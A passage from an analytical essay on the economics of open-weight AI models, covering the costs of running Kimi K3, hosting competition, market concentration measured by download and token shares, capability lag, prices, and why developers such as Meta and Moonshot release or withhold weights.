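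An organisation could buy the machines instead. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 GB300s, slightly more than Moonshot's recommended minimum. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) used recent purchase orders to put the price at about $5 million, or $5.7 million installed. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gave a range of $6 million to $6.5 million. The rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes, and needs liquid cooling, so few offices could house one. Electricity is a minor part of the cost, at about $1.1 million over five years by Data Gravity's estimate, even if the rate is high.

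### Skill and data

Kimi K3's unusual design caused trouble for the software that runs models. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model as breaking with convention "in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions". One engineer reported on Hugging Face that they first tried to run it with vLLM on 16 H200s, an older Nvidia processor. vLLM put about 130 gigabytes of weights on each processor instead of the expected 98, which left too little memory for conversations. SGLang, another open-source program, worked after the engineer specified the right network connection on each server and moved some temporary files off a shared disk. Someone who had never run a cluster of servers would have struggled to find either fix.

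But such knowledge spreads easily. LMSYS had free software ready on the day the weights came out, and the engineer posted their scripts for others to copy.

Fine-tuning requires even more memory. A common method of adjusting every weight takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the training software also stores the size and recent history of each adjustment. That is 128 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model and 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, which is more than two full racks hold. Other methods need less memory because they freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones, so a hobbyist can fine-tune the smaller model on a single gaming card.

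Suitable data can be harder to get than processors. A hospital that wants a model to summarise medical notes already has the notes, but it also needs examples of good summaries, clinicians with time to check them, and a legal basis for using patients' records. A company with many customers collects examples of this kind in the course of its business, while a newcomer has to write or buy them.

### Why users of open models return to cloud companies

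Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 on its own servers for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. On 30 July 2026, SemiAnalysis found the same minimum prices at every host on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. It listed seven hosts, including Moonshot, Together, Fireworks and DigitalOcean.

A host would charge $2.10 a day for an office worker who sends the model 100 requests daily, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Renting the smallest server at November's prices costs $2,083 a day, so an organisation would need nearly a thousand such workers before renting a server became cheaper, and one server might not handle all their requests.

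Sharing is cheaper mainly because a single user leaves most of the machine's capacity idle. To produce a token, the processors have to read billions of weights from memory, which takes longer than the calculation. Once they have read a weight, they can apply it to many users' requests in almost the same time as to one. The engineer with the H200s measured 16.8 tokens a second for one request and about 147 in total for 54 requests at once, although each user then waited about twice as long. At GPUTable's lowest H200 price of $1 an hour, a million tokens of output would have cost about $265 with one user and $30 with 54. Hosts with newer processors and more customers can lower the cost further.

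A large host can also fill quiet hours with other customers' work. Data Gravity estimates that an hour of use on a GB300 costs the rack's owner $2.88 if the rack is busy 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it costs about $46 at 5%. Price changes in 2026 added to the hosts' advantage. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell while GPU rents rose, so buying tokens became cheaper relative to renting the machines that produce them.

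Many users of open weights therefore return to cloud companies, possibly including some they had hoped to avoid. They are still better off than customers of a closed model. If Alder kept Wren closed and doubled its price, a customer who wanted to leave would have to adopt a different model and retest all their work. A Kimi K3 customer can move to another host and keep the same model. vLLM accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, as many commercial hosts do, so the move may take little more than a new web address and password. The customer can choose a host in their own country, and if every host drops the model, they can rent machines and run it themselves.

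Switching hosts does not solve problems that all hosts share. They buy processors from the same few manufacturers, so a shortage affects customers whichever host they choose. Any host can read the requests it handles unless it uses special protections, and it could save money by compressing the weights further without telling anyone. Less popular models may have only one host, or none.

### The argument from unequal compute

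Suppose two organisations both have the weights of Kimi K3, but one has eight B300s and the other has 8,000. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the first can run about eight coding sessions efficiently at once and the second about 8,000. If models do work that people used to do, the second organisation in effect has a thousand times as many staff, even though both have the same weights.

Open release can widen the gap between those who have compute and those who do not. A cloud company with vast data centres and a mediocre model of its own gets an excellent model for free, but someone with only a laptop cannot run it. Weights and compute are economic complements, like cars and petrol, so when one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. Extra compute can also improve each answer by letting the model reason for longer. Moonshot's published test scores, for example, come from the highest effort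 setting.

A thousand copies of a model can be less than a thousand times as useful as one. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. On a hard task where p is 0.1%, a thousand attempts raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 63%. On an easy one where p is 90%, they raise it only to almost 100%. Extra compute therefore helps most with very hard problems, such as finding a flaw in well-tested software, provided that someone can recognise a correct answer. The real advantage is smaller than in this calculation because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Many projects also depend on steps that extra copies cannot speed up, such as a clinical trial.

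Supporters of open release can reply that small models keep improving. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on one gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier on standard tests, though it warned that the lag in practical use might be longer. But the advances behind small models also help the organisations with the most compute. Moonshot says improvements in design and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability, yet K3 is nearly three times as large. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given level of ability, while those with the most compute reach the next one first.

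If the price of compute halves, a hobbyist and a cloud company can each buy twice as much, so the ratio between them stays the same. In 2026, however, the machines became more expensive. In *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, Mujtaba reported an estimate of $7.8 million for the components of Nvidia's next rack. The cost of an answer can still fall, because newer processors do more work per hour and software improves. A user on Hugging Face cited tests on GB300s in which a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead raised Kimi K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second per user. Such savings matter most to people who previously could not afford the model.

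For those people, reaching a minimum level of capability may matter more than matching the largest users. A clinic that translates leaflets needs a model that translates well, and loses nothing if a cloud company could translate a million leaflets in the same time. Kimi K3 is good enough for much work. On its model card, it scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 90.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where it scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3, both without tools. Moonshot acknowledged at the launch that K3 trailed both closed models overall, but a clinic might not notice the difference in its own work.

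This reply is much weaker where people compete. A tenant with one copy of Kimi K3 can understand a lease about as well as the landlord can. But if they go to court, a landlord with a thousand copies can search every earlier case for an argument, and the tenant has to answer whatever the search finds. In Kuhn and Stallman's terms, a minimum level of capability gives people freedom in decisions that mainly affect themselves, while unequal compute can give some of them power over others.

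The tenant could rent extra copies for an afternoon. If a hundred copies each wrote 100,000 tokens, the output would cost $150 at the hosts' July prices, plus a charge for the documents they read. In a short contest, then, access to compute depends largely on money and on whether a host has spare capacity. A closed model would serve the tenant just as well if its developer were willing to sell access. Data centre owners have a more lasting advantage in contests that run for years, such as a race to develop drugs, though publicly funded computing might reduce it. Data Gravity estimated in August that an owner who keeps a GB300 busy pays $2.88 an hour for it, excluding the cost of building the data centre. Renting the closely related B300 cost $10.85 an hour in late November.

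## Has open release made the AI market less concentrated?

Open models come from a much wider range of developers than they did in 2021, although a few Chinese companies have recently gained a large share. For AI as a whole, the answer depends on whether one measures text processed or money spent. By August 2026, open models were processing more text than closed ones on at least one large platform. But in a detailed study of spending from 2025, more than 95% of the money went to closed models.

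### Two measures of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Ten companies with equal shares give 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, and a monopoly gives 1. Squaring gives larger companies extra weight. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18.

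The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all participants, from 0 if they have equal shares to nearly 1 if one has everything. It equals the sum of the differences between the shares of every pair of companies, divided by the number of companies. For the three companies above, it is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.20.

If 97 hobbyists then enter the same market and attract no customers, the HHI stays at 0.38 but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.98. Easy entry alone can therefore produce a high Gini coefficient, so the HHI is the better guide to the market leaders' power.

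### Who makes the open models people download

In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues applied both measures to download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, covering June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads.

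For much of the analysis, Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automatic software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. The program vLLM, for example, downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run certain tests. When measuring changes in market share over time, the researchers also credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original.

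They divide the history into three periods. Before late 2022, most downloads were of small models that classify text and images or convert them into numbers for searching. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and American developers had more than 60%. In 2021 the HHI was around 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. (The paper's text seems to reverse these two figures, but the American share alone contributes at least 0.36 to the index for countries.)

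The second period began with the image generator Stable Diffusion in late 2022 and lasted until early 2024. Thousands of people made adapters for it, small add-on files that let a model produce a new style or subject. Developers outside the twenty largest increased their share of downloads from 20% to more than 50%, and the HHI fell sharply. Open release caused much of this change, because hobbyists could not have built and shared adapters without the weights.

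In the third period, from late 2024, concentration began to rise again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 14% of downloads in the year to August 2025. China's share reached 17.1%, ahead of the United States at 15.8%, while Google, Meta and OpenAI had become marginal. Even so, the ten largest publishers' shares that year added only about 0.05 to the HHI, far below the level that would concern a competition authority.

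That figure is low partly because it credits downloads to whoever uploaded the file. If a hobbyist uploads a compressed version of Meta's Llama, the yearly ranking counts its downloads as the hobbyist's, not as Meta's or America's. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of the year's downloads. They compress models or convert them to formats that run well on particular machines. This gives them some influence over which models ordinary users can run, but they depend on companies such as Alibaba and Meta for the models themselves.

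Longpre and colleagues also paid annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads. The percentages in the table are shares of these models' downloads.

| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
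| Mean number of parameters | 215 million | 827 million | 1.76 billion | 20.8 billion |

The third row shows that as more people published models, outsiders lost some of the means to study and rebuild them. In 2025, models with undisclosed training data overtook those with available data for the first time.

The mean size in the last row is misleading by itself because a small number of huge models pulled it up. The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million parameters, up from 326 million in 2023. Longpre and colleagues see a growing gap between users who can run models with many billions of parameters and typical developers, who lack the compute. That is plausible, since large models are expensive to run, but many people may choose a small model because it is all they need for sorting emails or searching documents.

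Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, while a student who reinstalls it on fifteen different days adds fifteen downloads. The data mix products that do not compete with each other, such as speech recognisers and chatbots. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, which has an interest in the success of open models. However, they released the data for others to check, and their findings on transparency and renewed concentration are not flattering to the company.

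*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed a narrower group of about 1,500 prominent language models until March 2026 and found much more concentration. In February 2026, people downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, which was 68% of all downloads for Qwen and the next eight major developers. That share alone contributes 0.47 to the HHI. Qwen was also the basis for 69% of that month's new adapted models, up from 1% in January 2024.

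Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, which may have inflated Qwen's lead, but Qwen was also well ahead in December. Much of the lead comes from very small models, which automated tests tend to download repeatedly. Use of hosted models was more evenly split. Among the most-used open models on the marketplace OpenRouter in January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of tokens and Xiaomi had 27.2%.

Leadership among open models has also changed quickly. Mistral's early models made Europe the leader in early 2024, with 58% of new adaptations, but Europe's share was 4% by February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. Developers can switch to a better base model for their next project, so a large share of downloads gives its holder less lasting power than the HHI might suggest.

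### Open models in the whole market

Competition among open models does not necessarily make the whole AI market competitive. If ten open developers split 20% of the market equally and two closed companies hold 40% each, the HHI is 0.10 among the open developers but 0.32 for the whole market.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration gave an early official assessment in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* (2024). It thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the companies that build the most advanced models, because few others could afford the compute, but it expected more competition among products built on those models. It also warned that open weights could create an impression of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff.

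Data on the whole market are scarce because AI companies rarely publish detailed usage figures. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses records from the marketplace OpenRouter. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives later figures from the same marketplace. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) gives a figure for large American companies, though its author works for Reflection, which develops open models.

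| Period | What the figure covers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models: about 80% | Nagle and Yue |
| May to September 2025 | Spending on OpenRouter | Closed models: over 95% | Nagle and Yue |
| One week in July 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI: 23% | Taboga |
| August 2026 | Tokens on Vercel's service | Open models: 56% | Kitson |
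| Published September 2026 | API use by US enterprises | Three largest providers: about 88% | World Economic Forum |

The four American companies' share of OpenRouter tokens was still 62% in January 2026. But the total number of tokens grew so fast that, even with a smaller share, their closed models processed nearly forty times as many in July 2026 as in January 2025. Open models did not gain all of the share that the four lost, because the remaining 77% includes closed models from other developers.

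Open models have a larger share of tokens than of revenue because their prices are lower. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones in 2025. If open models processed 56% of tokens at those prices, closed models would still account for 86% of revenue.

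Token counts have also become harder to interpret. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the marketplace processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, up from 5.4 trillion in a week a year earlier. Software agents, which call a model many times to finish one task, sent 79% of the tokens in November. Agents may reread their own work hundreds of times, and customers have good reason to use a cheap model for that. A model can therefore have a large share of tokens but a small share of the work that customers value most.

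OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market that Nagle and Yue studied, and it attracts people who like to switch between models. Its data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and most large companies' direct contracts, which favour closed models. They also exclude open models that people run on their own machines. In the figure for American enterprises, the HHI would be about 0.26 even if the three largest providers had equal shares.

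Company revenues show a similar imbalance. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August. Taboga puts Moonshot's at about $300 million in June, shortly before the company released Kimi K3. But Moonshot's revenue understates how much its models are used, because other hosts also sell access to them.

Open release has had its clearest effect on hosting. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025. Some open models had more than 20 hosts. The number of developers almost doubled, from 43 to 85, and most of the newcomers specialised in open models. New developers might have entered the market with closed models, but independent hosts need published weights. The NTIA expected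 more competition beyond the model developers, and this has happened in hosting.

Competition among closed models was also strong. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and a leading model typically kept its position for only a few months. Open release therefore does not explain all the turnover in the market.

### Why customers pay more for closed models

Nagle and Yue found that many customers chose closed models even when an open model was both cheaper and better on standard tests. They calculated that switching in those cases would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers about $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. That estimate extrapolates from OpenRouter data and considers only price and test scores, so customers may have had good reasons for some of this spending.

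Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. A bank also wants security guarantees, technical support and a supplier it can sue. A programmer may have spent months fitting a coding tool to one company's models. Customers do switch if the savings are large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

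In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a finished product than a closed one. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools, although developers' most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure and compute.

### How far open models lag behind

Researchers usually measure the capability lag as the time it takes an open model to match a closed model's score. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its October 2025 estimate as three months.

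More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. These estimates use different methods, but they give little sign that the lag has shrunk much over the past year.

Mozilla estimated that the best open models lag the best closed ones by 4.4 months, based on tests by the evaluator METR, which measures how long a software task a model can complete. Mozilla also estimated that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long, so the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

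The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Open models tend to trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and estimated a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, so the private results may be a better guide to ordinary work. All these comparisons leave out closed models that developers have not yet let outsiders test.

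Open models lag closed ones by a few months, so no company keeps a particular ability to itself for long. But by the time an open model catches up, closed developers have usually released something better, which gives them a lasting advantage with customers who need the best model available.

The NTIA was therefore only partly right about the most advanced models. Chinese developers of open models have come close enough to the American leaders to take customers from them. But they did so by training their own models, which was expensive, and publishing the weights did not remove that cost for anyone else.

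### The effect on prices

Competing hosts can sell the same open model, so a host that charges far more than its costs risks losing customers. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for its R1 model in January 2025, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, a model with similar abilities. At the end of that year, Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of equal measured intelligence.

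It is harder to tell how much open models have lowered the price of closed ones. Business Standard (2026) reported that the first edition of Mozilla's report found a fifty-fold fall in the price of a given level of performance and attributed much of it to open models. In this account, Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek cut prices within a few months in 2024, and the rest of the market had to respond. The September edition reports a fall of about sixty-fold over 45 months for models as good as GPT-4. Demirer and colleagues estimate a thousandfold fall for the best models of 2023, so the figure depends heavily on the starting point and the test.

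Better chips, more efficient software and competition among closed developers also reduced prices, and these studies do not isolate the effect of open release. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token still stayed fairly constant, because customers moved to better models as older ones became cheaper.

Open models are not always cheaper to run than closed ones. Taboga compared the cost of running the same large set of tests on different models. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $3,443 and Claude Fable 5 at $5,631. But Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI with somewhat lower scores, cost only $640. Kimi K3 cost more than Grok 4.5 partly because it wrote about twice as many tokens as the typical model.

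In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first time an open model's list price has risen. DeepSeek's customers could switch to another host, but they would save money only if that host had lower costs or accepted smaller profits. The prices for Kimi K3 in July showed that hosts do not always undercut the developer.

### What investors expected

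Financial markets offer indirect evidence about who gains from open release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines 47 model releases (23 open, 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025, comparing interest rates on long-term US government bonds 15 trading days before each release with rates up to 15 days after it. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one.

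In theory, people who expect either to be much richer or to face a catastrophe have less reason to save, which pushes long-term interest rates up. Investors may therefore have thought that open models made rapid growth or disaster more likely. Björkegren also suggests that they may have expected different people to receive the gains, or more companies to borrow to invest in AI. His data cover few releases and cannot distinguish between these explanations, and his method assumes that release dates were unrelated to other economic news. The results are tentative evidence that investors see open and closed AI differently, but they do not show that either kind makes the market more concentrated.

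Share prices provide more information about individual companies. Taboga found that the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value when investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, apparently because they thought AI would need fewer chips. After the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia fell by only 4.6%. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers of open models, fell the most, by 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models but have large businesses elsewhere, hardly moved.

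Other news affected share prices on the same days, including fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these losses. In his interpretation, open models move profits between companies instead of eliminating them. Companies with cloud services, popular products and loyal customers can benefit from a free model, while those that mainly sell access to their own model are at risk of losing business. If he is right, a strong open release may give customers more choice at first but make it harder for smaller independent developers to survive.

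## Why do developers release weights, and who decides on the next model?

A company that releases a frontier model's weights gives away something that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. It usually hopes to benefit in other ways, such as by selling the chips that run the model or reaching customers it could not serve itself. The company still decides what to train next and whether to release it. Meta, long the best-known American supporter of open release, kept its new flagship model closed in April 2026. It resumed open releases four months later but withheld its strongest models.

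### What developers get in return

Companies benefit from making the complements of their products cheap. Suppose a bank spends $100,000 a month on a closed model, of which $60,000 pays for computing and $40,000 is the developer's margin. If a free model does the same work, the bank can spend that $40,000 on more computing, so the money goes to the chipmaker and the cloud company instead of the closed model's developer.

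This gives Nvidia a reason to publish its Nemotron models, and cloud companies a reason to campaign for open weights. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, signed later, so a signature doesn't reliably show a company's commercial interest. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the debate.

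Meta earns most of its money from advertising. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them would not undercut its income as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's models the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's rules for the iPhone. The income argument is weaker now that Meta sells access to its Muse models.

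A widely used release can also make the developer's tools the standard. Meta created PyTorch, which many researchers use to build and train neural networks. Meta gave up sole authority over PyTorch when it handed the software to a foundation in 2022, but it still benefits when engineers learn the software it uses. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2024 that when other companies build with Meta's tools, Meta can more easily adopt what they invent.

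On the same call, Zuckerberg said that openness helped Meta recruit, because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that publishing research earns respect and attracts talented people. It is hard to tell how much openness matters for recruiting. In 2025 Meta hired researchers with enormous pay offers while it was becoming less open, so money may work just as well. Either way, the company gains researchers who can help build its next model, which people who download the current one do not.

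Developers' convictions are harder to separate from these interests. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a long essay in favour of open source. He warned that everyone would be worse off if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). By October, Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

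The essay and the decision are compatible if Zuckerberg thinks the strongest models are too dangerous to publish. They are also compatible if the company releases models only when doing so won't hurt its business. Volunteer projects such as BLOOM are better evidence that a belief in openness can lead developers to release weights, because these projects had little to sell. But they also lacked the money to keep up with the largest companies.

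### Why Chinese companies publish their best models

Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run short of compute. US export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing weights lets companies like Moonshot "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other firms have built (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Those firms can run Moonshot's model in their data centres while Moonshot still sells access on its own servers. Before the shortage, Moonshot had already promised to publish the weights, so this shortage did not cause the release. But Chan says Chinese developers talk about their limited compute "all the time".

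Nathan Lambert, a researcher who formerly helped build the open Olmo models, gives another practical reason in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026). He thinks Chinese companies first turned to open release because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. He also thinks most of them share OpenAI and Anthropic's basic aim of building the best model they can. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes ideology plays a part, but also that these companies are behind and know few people would pay for a second-best model from China.

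If Lambert and Ball are right, a Chinese developer that took the lead would have less reason to publish its weights. Alibaba's behaviour gives this some support. For years it published smaller Qwen models while selling its largest ones only through its cloud business. However, it announced an open 2.4-trillion-parameter model just after Kimi K3 appeared.

The Chinese state has its own reasons for allowing open release. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai. Lambert knew of no earlier public statement on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader, so the companies seem to have chosen open release before the state endorsed it. He suspects that officials see little danger in current models and want people to adopt them now so that the industry can profit later, as happened with Chinese cars and solar panels. Ball attributes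 about three quarters of the state's tolerance to a failure to take advanced AI seriously, and the rest to scarce compute and a habit of aggressive exporting. Both explanations are outsiders' guesses, and Ball's proportions are not based on measurement.

A country may also gain influence if people elsewhere build on its models. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that the most popular open models will affect which languages software handles well, which cultural assumptions it contains, and which countries' companies set technical defaults. Their download records are good evidence of adoption but not of cultural influence, since users can fine-tune a model to change its language and manner.

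Rivalry with China gives American developers a similar motive. Wang wants the centre of open AI development to remain in the United States, and said he would welcome Chinese developers using Meta's models. Lambert estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that October releases by Meta and the American start-up Reflection roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those releases, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than any Western one.

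A government that seeks influence this way gives up the power to cut other countries off from the model, which is part of the appeal for those countries. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* asks why any country would let a single American company or government control its relationship to such a powerful technology. A country with the weights on its own servers can keep using the current model whatever the developer or the developer's government decides, but it has no say over the next one.

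### Does "open" AI entrench large firms?

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue that even the most open AI systems do not by themselves give people democratic access, create meaningful competition or solve the problem of oversight. They reason that building models and running them at scale takes compute that a handful of corporations control. Preparing good training data also takes much more labour than downloading a public dataset. When a large company publishes a model or a software tool, outsiders improve it, learn to use it and build products around it. The company can use their work while keeping control of the infrastructure. Widder and colleagues conclude that "open" AI is "primed for corporate capture".

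The argument contains a modest claim, that openness is not enough to spread power, and a bolder one, that openness can help large firms keep theirs. Evidence since 2023 supports the modest claim well. For example, most people cannot afford a server that can run Kimi K3, so they depend on a hosting company.

The bolder claim has proved true for some firms but not for others. Cloud companies and chipmakers can earn money from any popular open model, whoever made it. Meta, the obvious example in 2023 of a large company releasing models, did much worse, as developers moved from its models to Chinese ones. Open release also helped dozens of independent hosting companies enter the market.

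The claim about outsiders' labour applies better to tools than to weights. Meta can use a volunteer's bug fix to PyTorch the next day. It cannot easily merge the weights from a volunteer's fine-tuned version of Llama into its next model, though it can learn from the method. Volunteers also benefit because they can use both the tool and the model.

Keeping models closed would not solve the problem Widder and colleagues describe, because the same firms would still own the compute and would also control the weights. Open Future accepts most of their analysis but argues that any alternative to the big companies still has to be open. It treats openness as one of several conditions, and also calls for public investment in compute and shared collections of data.

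### What licences reserve

Licences let a developer publish weights and still keep some of the income. The table compares recent terms from Moonshot, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), with Meta's, described in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) and Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026).

| Model | Released | Main conditions |
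|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months need a separate agreement |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | Very few, under the standard open-source licence Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months need a separate agreement; products must carry a label; no military or critical-infrastructure use |

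Moonshot's clause for Kimi K3 counts all the revenue of the hosting company and its affiliates, not just what they earn from the model. A large cloud company therefore needs an agreement before it earns anything from Kimi K3. The clause also covers altered versions, so a host cannot avoid it by fine-tuning the weights. Meta's earlier Llama 3.2 licence required special permission only from a few very large companies, but Moonshot's threshold is low enough to include many ordinary hosting companies.

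A hospital that installs Kimi K3 for its own doctors does not need such an agreement. The clause is aimed at the part of the market where open release increased competition most. In July, most hosts charged the same for Kimi K3 as Moonshot did. Payments to Moonshot might explain this, but the hosts may just have copied its list price.

Chinese developers differ in how many rights they reserve over their models. The developer website BestHub reports that MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model, including paid use of fine-tuned versions, while DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Licence terms vary more between individual companies, and even between two models from Meta, than they do between China and the United States in general.

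### When a developer stops releasing

In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that open source would keep power over AI from concentrating in a small number of companies (Fortune, 2025). By 2025 he had become more cautious, citing the risks of superintelligence and saying Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025).

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, and kept the weights private. *Life After Llama* calls this a pivot away from Meta's open-weights strategy. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). The first was Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, which Meta released in August. In September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights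 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta based it on August's Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory can run it. Muse Spark Open lost to Kimi K3 on a coding test, by 76.4 to 85, but beat every rival Meta listed on a test of choosing and using software tools. Meta therefore publishes useful models while keeping its best one closed, much as OpenAI and Google do.

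Anyone who had built a product on Llama could keep using it when Meta turned to closed models, though many had already switched to other models by then. Switching takes work, because a company has to repeat its fine-tuning and test the new model, but it is possible as long as another developer releases the weights of a good one.

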